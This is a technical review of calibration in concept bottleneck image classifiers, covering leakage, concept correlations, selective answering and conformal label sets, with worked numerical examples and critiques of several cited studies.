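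The meaning of a concept probability depends on how people labelled the concept. The original bird labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote for each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow counted as black-winged. A calibrated probability of 0.9 for "black wings" therefore means that 90% of the birds given that probability belong to a species labelled as black-winged, whether or not their wings are visible in the photograph.

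Attributes with several possible values, such as wing colour, cause another problem. CBMs usually split them into separate yes-or-no questions, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that classifiers trained this way typically give uncalibrated probabilities. The probabilities don't have to sum to one, so a model can give 0.6 for red and 0.6 for black, which cannot both be right if the wing has only one colour.

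### What the label head receives

The head receives the concept probabilities in a soft bottleneck, but only zeros and ones in a hard bottleneck. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) rounds each probability to zero or one. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez instead average the head's output over the possible combinations of zeros and ones.

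Koh and colleagues often used concept logits as inputs to the head that predicts the label. In one of their models, switching from logits to probabilities raised the species error from 19.9% to 22.4%. The choice also affects confidence, because concept probabilities of 0.95 and 0.999 differ by only about 0.05, but their logits are 2.9 and 6.9. A head that takes logits can therefore become much more confident in the label when a nearly certain concept becomes slightly more certain.

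Some concept bottleneck models (CBMs) use concept scores that are not probabilities. As Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) describe in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, post-hoc CBMs keep a pretrained network and use concept activation vectors to convert its activations into concept scores. Label-free CBMs take a list of concepts from a language model and use CLIP to score each image by its similarity to each concept's description. Park (2026) notes in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* that label-free CBMs standardise these scores. A score of 2 is therefore two standard deviations above the concept's average.

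Applying a sigmoid to such scores does not turn them into meaningful probabilities. Suppose 2% of images show a red beak. An image with an average score for "red beak" has a standardised value of 0, which the sigmoid turns into 0.5, although hardly any images with that score show one. Getting meaningful probabilities requires images with concept labels and a function fitted to map scores to observed frequencies. The label head still ends in a softmax, so its confidence can be calibrated even if the concept scores can't be read as probabilities.

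*Concepts Worth Having* (2026) measured the calibration of concept predictions in three models built with vision-language models: LaBo, LF-CBM and VLG-CBM. These models' predictions were generally worse calibrated than those of VH-CBM, which also learns from some human concept labels, although LF-CBM did well on one dataset. These results do not cover the calibration of the final labels.

### Three ways to train the two parts

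Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes, which differ in what the label head learns from.

| Training | Concept predictor learns from | Label head learns from | Label head receives in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Concept labels | True concepts, 0 or 1 | Predicted concepts |
| Sequential | Concept labels | Predicted concepts | Predicted concepts |
| Joint | Concept and class labels | Predicted concepts | Predicted concepts |

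Joint training minimises the sum of a label loss and the concept losses, with a weight $\lambda$ on the latter:

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept } j}$$

At $\lambda = 0$, the model is an ordinary network whose "concepts" need not mean anything. With a small $\lambda$, Havasi and colleagues trained a joint model that identified the bird species correctly in 82.1% of photographs but got all 112 concepts right in only 0.1%. Such concept values can carry information about the label beyond their stated meaning, which is called leakage.

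### A shift inside the model

In independent training, the head learns only from concept values of 0 or 1, but in use it receives values such as 0.7. This is a distribution shift even if every photograph comes from the same source as the training data. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025) describe it as a train-test mismatch in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*.

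The training data do not determine the head's output for concept probabilities between 0 and 1. Suppose one head uses the logit $6(c_1 + c_2) - 9$ and another uses $6(c_1^2 + c_2^2) - 9$. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so the two heads agree on every training example and have the same loss. But when both concepts have a probability of 0.7, the first head gives the label a probability of 0.35 and the second gives it 0.04.

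Koh and colleagues attribute part of their results on knee X-rays to this mismatch. The independent model had a slightly larger error than the sequential one (0.435 compared with 0.418 on a four-level scale), but it did best when the true values replaced all the predicted concepts. On the bird images, the two models had almost the same error rate, but their confidence may still have differed.

Zhang and colleagues write that sequential training avoids the mismatch because the head learns from predicted concepts. This is only partly true if the concept predictor and the head train on the same photographs. The concept predictor has been fitted to those photographs, so its probabilities are closer to the true zeros and ones on them than on new images. The head may therefore learn to give the predicted concepts too much weight. Training the head on images that the concept predictor was not trained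 on would prevent this.

### Summing over the possible concepts

An independently trained head can also be used without giving it any fractional values. Joren, Marx and Ustun (2024) derive the method in *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards*. Let $c$ be a combination of zeros and ones for the $k$ concepts. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid c, x)\,p(c \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid c)\,p(c \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid c)\prod_{j=1}^{k} p(c_j \mid x)$$

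The first step is always valid because it lists every possible combination of concepts and weights each by its probability. The next step assumes that the image adds no information about the label once the concepts are known. CBMs implicitly make this assumption, according to *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers. The last step assumes that the concepts are independent given the image. The head supplies $p(y \mid c)$ and the concept predictor supplies $p(c_j \mid x)$. The head now receives only zeros and ones, as it did in training.

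A computer can easily handle the sum for 17 concepts, which has 131,072 terms, but the sum for 112 concepts has about $5 \times 10^{33}$ and has to be estimated by sampling. Each draw sets every concept to 1 with its predicted probability and to 0 otherwise, and the head is run on the result. The estimate is the average of the head's outputs over many draws. Havasi and colleagues used 200 draws, which gives a standard error of at most 0.035 for any label probability.

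Joren and colleagues compared CBMs with and without this sum, using the same concept predictor and head. The models could leave uncertain images to a person, and the researchers measured the share that each model classified without help. At the strictest of four thresholds, the sum raised this share from 17.3% to 74.0% for warblers but lowered it from 26.9% to 0% for flycatchers. The flycatcher figures are all multiples of 1/52, so they probably come from only 52 test images. The experiment tests failure detection and doesn't measure calibration.

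### One pair of concepts, several confidences

Suppose a model that tells yellow warblers from other birds gives a photograph a probability of 0.7 for each of two concepts, "yellow wing" ($c_1$) and "yellow breast" ($c_2$). Its head, trained on true concepts, computes the logit $6(c_1 + c_2) - 9$. The table shows the warbler probability for each combination of concepts, and how likely that combination is if the concepts are independent or perfectly correlated (always present or absent together).

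| Concepts present | Logit | Warbler probability | Chance if independent | Chance if perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 0.953 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Exactly one | −3 | 0.047 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Neither | −9 | 0.0001 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Averaging the warbler probabilities, weighted by the chance of each combination of concepts, gives 0.49 if the concepts are independent and 0.67 if they are perfectly correlated. Feeding the two concept probabilities directly into the head instead gives a logit of 6 × 1.4 − 9 = −0.6, or a warbler probability of only 0.35.

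The value of 0.35 is wrong however the concepts are related. Each concept is absent in 30% of such cases, so both must be present in at least 40%, and the warbler probability must lie between 0.41 and 0.67. Direct input gives the wrong value because it averages the logits and then applies the sigmoid, whereas the sum applies the sigmoid first and then averages the probabilities. The "neither" case has a logit of −9, which greatly lowers the average logit. It affects the average probability much less because its warbler probability is hardly lower than that of the "exactly one" case.

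The error can also be in the opposite direction, as the next table shows. Its last column gives the warbler probability after a person confirms that the wing is yellow.

| Method | Both concepts at 0.7 | Both concepts at 0.9 | Wing confirmed, breast at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct input | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Rounding to 0 or 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Sum, independent concepts | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
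| Sum, perfectly correlated concepts | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

If the concepts are independent, direct input gives a warbler probability that is too low when both concepts have probability 0.7 and too high when both have probability 0.9. Rounding discards the uncertainty about the concepts. An intervention has the largest effect when the concepts are perfectly correlated, because knowing that the wing is yellow then also tells us the colour of the breast.

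### Are real concepts independent?

Whether a model's uncertainties about two concepts are related depends on why it is unsure. If a leaf covers the wing and the breast is out of focus, the two uncertainties may be unrelated. If the whole bird is in deep shade and could be either yellow or grey all over, the concepts are present or absent together. A model that outputs only a probability of 0.7 for each concept does not distinguish these cases.

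Concepts in the bird dataset are likely to be strongly correlated, because all birds of a species have the same concept labels. If a model can't distinguish between two species, it is uncertain about every concept on which they differ, and all of those concepts depend on which species the bird is. Havasi and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which concepts such as fur and scales exclude each other. If a model gives each a probability of 0.5 and treats them as independent, it gives a probability of 0.25 to an animal having both.

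Park's results show that treating concepts as independent can give very poor probabilities for their combination. On the whole combination of 112 bird concepts, the log loss was 16.6 for a standard hard CBM and 1.2 for his own model, which represents the concepts as a mixture of typical combinations. The geometric mean of the probability given to the true combination was about 6 in 100 million for the standard model and 0.30 for Park's. Accuracy on individual concepts rose only from 95.2% to 96.1%, so most of the improvement probably comes from modelling how concepts occur together. The stochastic CBMs of Vandenhirtz and colleagues also learn such correlations.

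### Calibrated concepts, miscalibrated label

Concept-level calibration compares each concept's probability with how often the concept is present, while label-level calibration compares the final confidence with how often the label is right. Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of two concepts used to identify warblers in 1,000 photographs, and each concept is present in 700 of them. Both concept probabilities are then perfectly calibrated, but the number of warblers still depends on how many photographs contain both concepts.

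| | Independent concepts | Perfectly correlated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs with a yellow wing | 700 | 700 |
| Photographs with a yellow breast | 700 | 700 |
| Photographs with both | 490 | 700 |
| Warblers | 487 | 667 |
| Confidence in "other bird", direct input | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Share of these predictions that are right | 51% | 33% |

With direct input, the model is overconfident by 14 percentage points in one case and 32 in the other. Summing while assuming the concepts are independent gives a calibrated label in the first case but not in the second. Correcting the concept probabilities cannot help, because they are already right. No formula that uses only the two values of 0.7 can be right in both cases, because those values are the same in both but the frequency of warblers differs.

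Temperature scaling of the label cannot fully correct the second case either, because it cannot raise the warbler probability above 0.5. Platt scaling, which Joren and colleagues suggest for calibrating the parts of a CBM, also fits an offset, so it could reach 0.67. But it would need to be fitted to the final label probability on images like these, not to the concepts and the head separately.

Calibrated concepts can still give a miscalibrated label even when the concepts are independent given each image, as the derivation requires. Suppose an expert could see the colour of every bird in the 1,000 photographs. Each image would leave no uncertainty about the concepts, so they would count as independent given the image. But 700 of the birds might be yellow all over and 300 not yellow at all, which is the perfectly correlated case. For the sum to give a calibrated label, the concepts must be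 independent among images that get the same concept probabilities. The problem is again grouping loss, where the model gives the same probabilities to images that show different things.

### Calibrated label, miscalibrated concepts

A label can also be calibrated by accident. Suppose another 1,000 photographs get 0.7 for both concepts, but each concept is present in only 590 of them, independently of the other. About 350 of the birds are then warblers. Feeding the concept probabilities directly into the head gives a warbler probability of 0.35, so the label is calibrated even though both concept probabilities are 11 percentage points too high. The error in the concept probabilities cancels the error from feeding fractions into the head.

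Correcting the concepts alone would upset this balance. If both concept probabilities are set to the correct value of 0.59, feeding them directly to the head gives a logit of −1.92 and a warbler probability of 0.13, which is 22 percentage points too low. Summing over the concept combinations with the corrected probabilities gives the right answer, 0.35. Anyone who recalibrates the concepts of a trained CBM therefore needs to check the label's calibration again, and may have to refit the head.

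Sequential training can produce a calibrated label from miscalibrated concepts without any such accident. If 355 of every 1,000 training photographs with the scores 0.7 and 0.7 show warblers, the head can learn to output 0.355 for that pair, whether or not 0.7 is the right probability for either concept. One also cannot tell from the label probability how the error is divided between the concepts, because the head in the example uses only the sum of the two scores, so 0.9 and 0.5 give the same result as 0.7 and 0.7.

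Measuring calibration at one level therefore cannot replace measuring it at the other. Park reports an average concept ECE of 2.4% for the standard hard CBM on the bird photographs. Concept ECE is computed for each concept separately and would be zero in both columns of the table above, even though the label is overconfident by 14 points in one and 32 in the other.

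## When do concept-based methods improve confidence estimates?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) can be well calibrated on concepts but poorly calibrated on the final label, so its final confidence needs a separate test. A fair test compares the CBM with an ordinary network that has the same backbone, the part that turns an image into features. In the tests described earlier, ECE differed by several percentage points between pretrained networks, so a change of backbone alone could produce a difference that researchers credit to concepts.

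The two models also need similar accuracy. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so a classifier that is right on 99% of images can be overconfident by at most one percentage point on average, while one that is right on 70% can be overconfident by 30. Each model should have its own temperature, fitted on the same labelled images. Temperature scaling alone can remove most of a network's ECE, so beating an uncorrected network is weak evidence that a concept-based method improves calibration. Finally, researchers should report ECE for the labels as well as the concepts. Each comparison described below fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

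### Modelling how concepts occur together

A standard CBM computes one logit per concept. Stochastic CBMs, which Vandenhirtz and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead compute a probability distribution over all the concept logits together:

$$\eta \mid x \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu(x), \Sigma(x)), \qquad P(c_j = 1 \mid \eta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta_j}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the list of concept logits, $\mu(x)$ is the list of their means, and the matrix $\Sigma(x)$ describes how much they vary and which of them rise and fall together. For each image, the model samples 100 sets of logits, converts each logit to a probability, and uses that probability to sample the concept as 0 or 1. It then runs the label head on each set of concept values and averages the resulting label probabilities.

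In the warbler example, both concepts had a probability of 0.7, and the correct label probability was 0.49 if they were independent and 0.67 if they always occurred together. Suppose half the draws give both concepts a probability of 0.95 and the other half give both 0.45. Each concept still averages 0.7, but the chance that both are present is (0.95² + 0.45²)/2, or 0.55, instead of 0.49. The warbler probability becomes 0.54. The model can reach values between the two extremes by learning how strongly the logits vary together.

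Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested one version with a single matrix for the whole dataset and another that computes a new matrix for each image. They compared both with a hard CBM, a model that uses concept embeddings, and an autoregressive CBM. Concept embeddings represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one probability. The autoregressive CBM predicts the concepts one at a time, each from the image and the concepts already predicted. The table shows concept-level ECE, averaged over the concepts.

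| Model | Birds (CUB) | CIFAR-10 | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 2.44% | 4.93% | 22.38% |
| Concept embeddings | 3.25% | 7.11% | 23.55% |
| Autoregressive CBM | 2.73% | 6.07% | 13.54% |
| Stochastic CBM, one matrix | 2.33% | 2.88% | 20.10% |
| Stochastic CBM, matrix per image | 1.85% | 2.22% | 15.57% |

These values can be compared with the concept error rate, because a model that rounded every concept probability to 0 or 1 would have a concept ECE equal to its error rate. For the hard CBM, that rate is about 5% on the birds and 14% on CIFAR-10. The fall in concept ECE from 2.44% to 1.85% on the birds is therefore modest, while the fall from 4.93% to 2.22% on CIFAR-10 is larger in both absolute and relative terms. But the CIFAR-10 concept labels come from CLIP, which compared each image with the description of a concept and with its negation. Calibrated probabilities on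 CIFAR-10 therefore match how often CLIP labels a concept as present, and those labels can be wrong.

The synthetic data are tables of numbers, not images, and their concepts come from logits drawn from one fixed normal distribution. The stochastic model assumes a similar structure, yet the autoregressive model had the lowest ECE. On the bird images, the autoregressive model had a higher ECE than the hard CBM but a better Brier score (3.75% compared with 3.93%), so the ranking at concept level depends on the measure. The autoregressive model also took about 15 times as long to run on the bird test set.

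The comparison meets two of the four conditions. All the models share a backbone, and their label accuracies are within about 2 percentage points of each other on the bird images and 3.5 on CIFAR-10. But Vandenhirtz and colleagues did not measure the ECE of the label predictions, include an ordinary network, or correct the concept probabilities of the other models.

That last omission matters because concept ECE treats each concept separately, so modelling which concepts occur together does not directly improve the score. Random logits can improve it simply by lowering confidence, much as a temperature above 1 does. For example, a fixed logit of 4 gives a probability of 0.98, but an equal mix of logits 7 and 1, which also averages 4, gives an average probability of 0.87. If the hard CBM's concept predictions were overconfident, fitting a temperature to them might have achieved some of the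 same gain.

### Later models and the calibration of the label

Park repeated the comparison in 2026 with his latent class CBM. It uses the image to predict the probability of each of up to 200 typical combinations of concepts, and treats the concepts as independent within each combination. He also added this structure to concept embeddings and tested an energy-based CBM, which scores how well the image, concepts and label fit together. The table again shows concept-level ECE.

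| Model | Birds (CUB) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 2.42% | 5.17% | 4.16% |
| Stochastic CBM, matrix per image | 1.79% | 2.35% | 1.67% |
| Latent class CBM | 1.09% | 0.97% | 1.47% |
| Concept embeddings | 3.13% | 7.51% | 6.96% |
| Concept embeddings with latent classes | 0.77% | 1.36% | 2.03% |
| Energy-based CBM | 3.12% | 10.88% | 12.09% |

Park's figures for the stochastic model closely match those originally reported. Adding latent classes improved concept calibration further on all three datasets. The energy-based model also represents relations between concepts, but it had a higher ECE than the hard CBM on every dataset, so modelling those relations is not enough by itself to improve calibration.

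*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the loss to handle datasets with wrong concept labels. The new loss compares each recorded concept label with one drawn from the model's prediction, and leaves the model unchanged where the two agree. On average, this multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to the recorded label. Updates are therefore smaller, and they shrink most for labels to which the model already assigns a high probability.

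Penaloza and colleagues describe the loss as equivalent to learning the posterior distribution of the concepts, but the gradient they derive does not lead to calibrated probabilities. Suppose a fraction $q$ of similar images show a yellow wing and the model gives that concept a probability $p$. The average gradient is zero when

$$q(1-p)^2 = (1-q)p^2, \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{p}{1-p} = \sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

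If 90% of the images show a yellow wing, training converges to a predicted probability of 0.75. The logit is half what it should be, which is equivalent to applying a temperature of 2. A temperature of 0.5 would correct this, but users of the uncorrected probabilities should expect them to be underconfident.

Park also measured the label's ECE while varying his model's settings. With one latent class, the concepts are independent given the image, and the label's ECE was 10.2% on CIFAR-10 and 4.7% on CIFAR-100. With 200 latent classes and no other changes, it fell to 6.3% on CIFAR-10 and 3.5% on CIFAR-100. This is direct evidence that modelling how concepts occur together can improve the final confidence, although accuracy also rose, by 2 and 4 percentage points respectively.

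However, adding latent classes did not always lower the label's ECE. On CIFAR-10, ten latent classes described the combinations of concepts much better than one did, but the ECE rose to 11.4%. On CIFAR-100, the ECE was higher with 50 or 100 latent classes than with one.

The weight of the concept loss in training had an even larger effect on CIFAR-10:

| Weight of concept loss | Label accuracy | Label ECE | Concept ECE |
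|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75.0% | 5.64% | 1.73% |
| 0.3 | 74.2% | 1.33% | 1.08% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 6.32% | 0.97% |
| 3 | 69.3% | 9.43% | 1.03% |

The last three settings have almost the same concept ECE, but their label ECE ranges from 1.3% to 9.4%. Choosing the setting with the best-calibrated concepts would give a label ECE almost five times the lowest. Label ECE falls and then rises as the weight increases, perhaps because the label predictions go from overconfident to underconfident. In that case, fitting a temperature to the label predictions could remove much of the error at both low and high weights.

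Park's model can also use an extra loss that trains the label head on the true concepts, which prepares it for corrections by people. Raising the weight of this loss from 0 to 3 increased average accuracy during interventions from 82.8% to 84.6%, but raised the label's ECE without interventions from 5.3% to 7.2%. These tests include neither an ordinary network nor temperature scaling, so they show what affects a CBM's confidence but not whether using concepts improves it.

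Concept probabilities are more clearly useful in practice when people use them to choose which concepts to check. In Park's tests on the birds, a simulated user corrected the five concepts with probabilities closest to 0.5, one after another. This raised the stochastic CBM's accuracy to 87.9%, compared with 76.1% when the user corrected five random concepts. For this strategy, the probabilities must identify the most uncertain concepts, but they do not have to match the observed frequencies exactly.

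### Answering only when confidence is high

*Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* uses the label's probability to decide whether a model should answer. Joren and colleagues compute this probability by summing over the possible concepts, as described earlier. For a yes-or-no label with probability $p$ and a threshold $\tau$ below 0.5, the model answers "no" if $p < \tau$, answers "yes" if $p > 1-\tau$, and otherwise leaves the image to a person.

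They prove that if the label's probability is calibrated, at least a fraction $1-\tau$ of the model's answers are right. With $\tau = 0.1$, the model answers only when its confidence exceeds 0.9, so if it is calibrated, at least 90% of its answers are right. The proof does not depend on concepts, so it applies to any calibrated classifier.

Joren and colleagues call for calibrated concept probabilities and a calibrated label head, but as the previous section showed, these do not guarantee the calibrated label that the proof requires. Suppose some photographs get a calibrated probability of 0.25 for each of the two warbler concepts. Summing as if the concepts were independent gives a warbler probability of 0.08, so the model answers "other bird" with confidence 0.92. But if the concepts always occur together, the true chance of a warbler is 0.24, so only 76% of these answers are right instead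 of the promised 90%.

As an alternative, Joren and colleagues suggest treating the label's probability only as a score and choosing the threshold on labelled images. The scores must rank images well but need not be calibrated, and the method works equally well for an ordinary network.

With a CBM, unlike an ordinary network, a person can also intervene on the unanswered images by confirming whether certain concepts are present. To choose which concept to ask about, Joren and colleagues calculate

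$$\text{gain}_k = q_k(1-q_k)\,\bigl(f_{k=1} - f_{k=0}\bigr)^2$$

where $q_k$ is the probability of concept $k$, and $f_{k=1}$ and $f_{k=0}$ are the label probabilities if it turns out to be present or absent. In the original warbler example, with both concepts at 0.7 and independent, confirming a yellow wing raises the warbler probability to 0.68 and ruling it out lowers it to 0.03. The gain is 0.21 × 0.65², or about 0.09. A concept with a probability of 0.5 that could change the label's probability only from 0.48 to 0.50 has a gain of 0.0001. It is more uncertain than the wing, but asking about it would be a waste of time.

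The next table shows the share of images each model classified without passing them on, at $\tau = 0.1$. The last column gives this share after people confirmed concepts within a budget of 20%.

| Task | Ordinary network | CBM without the sum | CBM with the sum | CBM with the sum and confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warblers | 100% | 74.0% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Flycatchers | 82.7% | 44.2% | 36.5% | 100% |
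| Melanoma | 0% | 0% | 14.3% | 72.9% |
| Skin cancer | 0% | 0% | 36.6% | 39.0% |

Without human help, the ordinary network handled more of the bird images than either CBM, but the CBM with the sum handled more of the skin images. The skin results are uncertain because the test sets were small. The melanoma figures are all multiples of 1/70, so they probably come from only 70 images. At a threshold of 0.2, the ordinary network also handled more of the skin cancer images than the CBM with the sum (86.6% compared with 36.6%).

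Confirmation brought the largest gains, but it gave the CBM information that the ordinary network lacked. A fairer comparison would let people spend the same time labelling images for the ordinary network. The CBM might still perform better where confirming a concept takes less skill than naming the class. Joren and colleagues point out that non-experts may recognise a red wing even if they cannot identify the species.

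### Counting the top-ranked concepts

*Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) uses concepts to detect wrong predictions by CLIP. Its method, ORCA, requires no training. Each class has a list of $K$ concepts, such as "humps on back" for a camel. ORCA uses CLIP to measure how similar the image is to every concept of every class, then takes the $K$ most similar concepts. The predicted class is the one with the most concepts among these $K$, and the confidence is the fraction that belong to that class. If camel concepts fill three of the top five places, the confidence is 0.6.

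A second version, ORCA-R, gives higher places more weight. The weight of place $i$ is proportional to $\log(K + 2 - i)$, which for five places gives 0.27, 0.24, 0.21, 0.17 and 0.11. Camel concepts in places 1, 2 and 4 then give a confidence of 0.68, compared with 0.54 for places 1, 4 and 5. A mixture of concepts from several classes lowers the confidence and shows which classes CLIP may be confusing. When CLIP classified a photograph of a ship as a car, the top concepts included "road vehicle" and "four wheels", probably because the image showed a road.

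Nguyen and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve and the share of wrong predictions accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of correct ones. The table shows both measures for CLIP with a vision transformer. The middle method applies softmax to the average similarity of each class's concepts, so it uses concepts but does not rank them.

| Dataset | ROC area: class names, softmax | ROC area: concepts, softmax | ROC area: ORCA-R | Errors passed: class names, softmax | Errors passed: concepts, softmax | Errors passed: ORCA-R |
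|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9% | 89.3% | 89.0% | 58.7% | 58.8% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2% | 82.5% | 83.4% | 71.1% | 67.4% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | 79.4% | 80.8% | 80.9% | 72.9% | 71.3% | 71.7% |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 76.4% | 73.9% | 77.6% | 80.2% | 77.5% | 71.3% |
| RESISC45 (aerial) | 77.9% | 77.5% | 78.2% | 80.4% | 82.3% | 76.5% |

ORCA-R cut the share of errors that pass by 9 percentage points on EuroSAT compared with ordinary CLIP. On ImageNet, the simpler version did best, cutting it by 3.7 points. Most of the increase in ROC area on ImageNet came from using concepts at all, since softmax over concept averages did almost as well as ORCA-R. Both concept methods also classified more ImageNet images correctly than ordinary CLIP (63.2% compared with 58.4%), so they had a different set of errors to detect.

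In other cases, a softmax score ranked errors better. With both versions of CLIP, at least one softmax method had a larger ROC area than ORCA on CIFAR-10. With the version based on a ResNet-101, ordinary softmax confidence also had a slightly larger area on CIFAR-100, 80.7% against 80.5%. On the aerial images, averaging over several phrasings of the class names gave 78.4%, just above ORCA-R. These differences are all below one percentage point, so concepts have no clear effect on the overall ranking on these datasets.

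None of these results is about calibration. The simpler version of ORCA can output only ten different values when each class has ten concepts, and predictions that score 0.6 are not necessarily right 60% of the time. A correction fitted on labelled images could turn the scores into probabilities, but Nguyen and colleagues did not fit one or report ECE.

Their results do show that temperature can strongly affect ranking when there are many classes. Another method they tested divides CLIP's logits by 1,000 before applying softmax. On ImageNet, this lowered the vision transformer's area under the ROC curve from 79.4% to 70.5% without changing any predictions. Researchers fit far smaller temperatures for calibration, but a fair comparison should still report ranking before and after the correction.

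### Label sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible labels instead of a probability for one label. Zhang and colleagues build such sets from concepts in their paper on uncertainty-aware CBMs. For each class, their model learns a prototype, which is a list of zeros and ones marking the concepts an image of that class should show. The distance from an image to a class is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted concept probabilities and the prototype. If the model predicts probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 for two concepts, the distance is 0.4 to the prototype (1, 1) and 1.2 to (1, 0).

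The method measures the distance from each image in a labelled calibration set to its true class, and finds the cut-off $t$ that 95% of these distances do not exceed. For a new image, the set contains every class within that distance. In the example, a cut-off of 0.5 gives one label, a cut-off of 1.3 gives both, and a cut-off of 0.3 gives an empty set. Conformal prediction then guarantees

$$P(\text{true label is in the set}) \ge 0.95$$

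provided that the calibration images and the new ones are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. Images drawn at random from the same source meet this condition.

The guarantee holds on average over all images. If the sets contain the true label for 99% of the clear images and 59% of the blurred ones, and a tenth of the images are blurred, coverage is still 95%. The guarantee does not limit the size of the sets, ensure that the predicted concepts are right, or give the probability of any one label in the set. It holds for any measure of distance, even a poor one, so an ordinary network has it too. A CBM would have an advantage only if its sets were smaller or easier to understand.

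Zhang and colleagues compared their prototypes with logistic regression on the same predicted concepts. They define set accuracy as the share of sets that contain the true label, and report 95.0% for the prototypes on the birds, even though 53.3% of those sets were empty. An empty set cannot contain the true label, so the 95.0% must refer only to the non-empty sets. The last column of the table estimates coverage over all images by multiplying set accuracy by the share of non-empty sets, which in this case gives 95.0% × 46.7%, or 44%.

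| Dataset | Method | Non-empty sets with the true label | Empty sets | Implied coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | Prototypes | 95.0% | 53.3% | 44% |
| Birds (CUB) | Logistic regression | 92.1% | 29.5% | 65% |
| Skin lesions (Derm7pt) | Prototypes | 94.4% | 0% | 94% |
| Skin lesions (Derm7pt) | Logistic regression | 87.3% | 0% | 87% |
| Everyday objects (RIVAL10) | Prototypes | 99.9% | 5.4% | 95% |
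| Everyday objects (RIVAL10) | Logistic regression | 100.0% | 5.1% | 95% |

The implied coverage on the everyday objects is almost exactly the guaranteed 95%, which supports this reading of the figures, but both methods fall far short on the birds. Zhang and colleagues note that accuracy on the birds was much lower in testing than in training. If the concept predictor had been trained on the calibration images, its distances there would be too short and the cut-off too strict, which would explain the empty sets. The calibration and test images would then not be exchangeable, so the guarantee would not apply.

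On the skin lesion images, the prototypes came close to the target coverage, but their prediction sets contained an average of 3.4 of the 5 possible diagnoses. Logistic regression gave smaller sets, averaging 2.2 diagnoses, but missed the target. Zhang and colleagues conclude that prototypes provide better uncertainty calibration. If calibration means coverage, their results support this conclusion for the skin lesions but not for the bird images.

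*Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) presents a newer conformal method for the concept labels that a CBM learns from. It uses a language model to list concepts for each class and an object detector to find them in the training images. It keeps a concept if the detector's confidence exceeds a threshold, which is set on a calibration set so that three average losses stay below chosen limits for new images from the same source. The first loss measures how well the kept concepts match the image compared with concepts of other classes, the second how well they represent all the concepts listed for the class, and the third how varied they are.

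Li and Huai kept all three losses within their limits on three datasets, and their CBM classified 75.5% of the birds correctly, compared with 74.4% for the better of two earlier methods. But the guarantee allows concepts that are not in the images, because adding a concept to the set can never increase any of the three losses, even if the detector found it by mistake. A set full of false detections can therefore satisfy all three limits, and a CBM trained on it could have well-calibrated probabilities for concepts that the images do not show.

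## When do concept-based methods make confidence misleading?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) shows concept probabilities so people can check the reasons behind a label. These probabilities are misleading when they contain hidden information about the label, or when they track something other than the named concept. In both cases the label can still be accurate and well calibrated, so people can't detect the problem from the label's confidence.

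### How leakage changes what 0.97 means

Suppose a CBM has to distinguish two equally common species of warbler, A and B, and its only concept is "yellow wing". The wing is yellow in 95% of the photographs of each species, so the concept doesn't help distinguish them. A concept predictor that outputs 0.95 for every photograph is calibrated, but the label head can do no better than chance.

In joint training, the label loss also changes the concept predictor. The network can recognise the species from other features, such as the bill, so it can lower the label loss by raising the concept output $c$ to 0.97 for species A and lowering it to 0.93 for species B. The head then learns to magnify the difference. The table assumes the head's logit for species A is $200(c - 0.95)$.

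| | Without leakage | With leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Concept output for A and B | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.97 and 0.93 |
| Average concept loss | 0.199 | 0.203 |
| Average label loss | 0.693 | 0.018 |
| Label accuracy | 50% | 100% |
| Label confidence | 50% | 98% |

The leak adds less than 0.005 to the concept loss and removes 0.675 from the label loss, so it lowers the total loss even if the concept loss has a weight of 100. An output of 0.97 now indicates species A rather than a 97% chance of a yellow wing. Concept-level ECE barely changes. Each output is off by two percentage points, and with ten equal bins the two errors cancel, so the ECE is zero.

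The model's confidence becomes misleading when someone intervenes on the concept. A person who confirms that the wing is yellow sets the concept to 1, which gives a logit of 10 and a confidence of more than 99.99% in species A, even if the bird belongs to species B. If people supply the true concept for every photograph, the model is almost certain of all its predictions, but only half of them are correct.

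Leakage can occur even when the concept detector and the classifier are trained separately. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to detect the handwritten digits 4 and 5, using only images of other digits. They then froze it and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept probabilities. Because no image showed a 4 or a 5, accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The probabilities varied slightly with the shape of each digit, and the second network used that variation.

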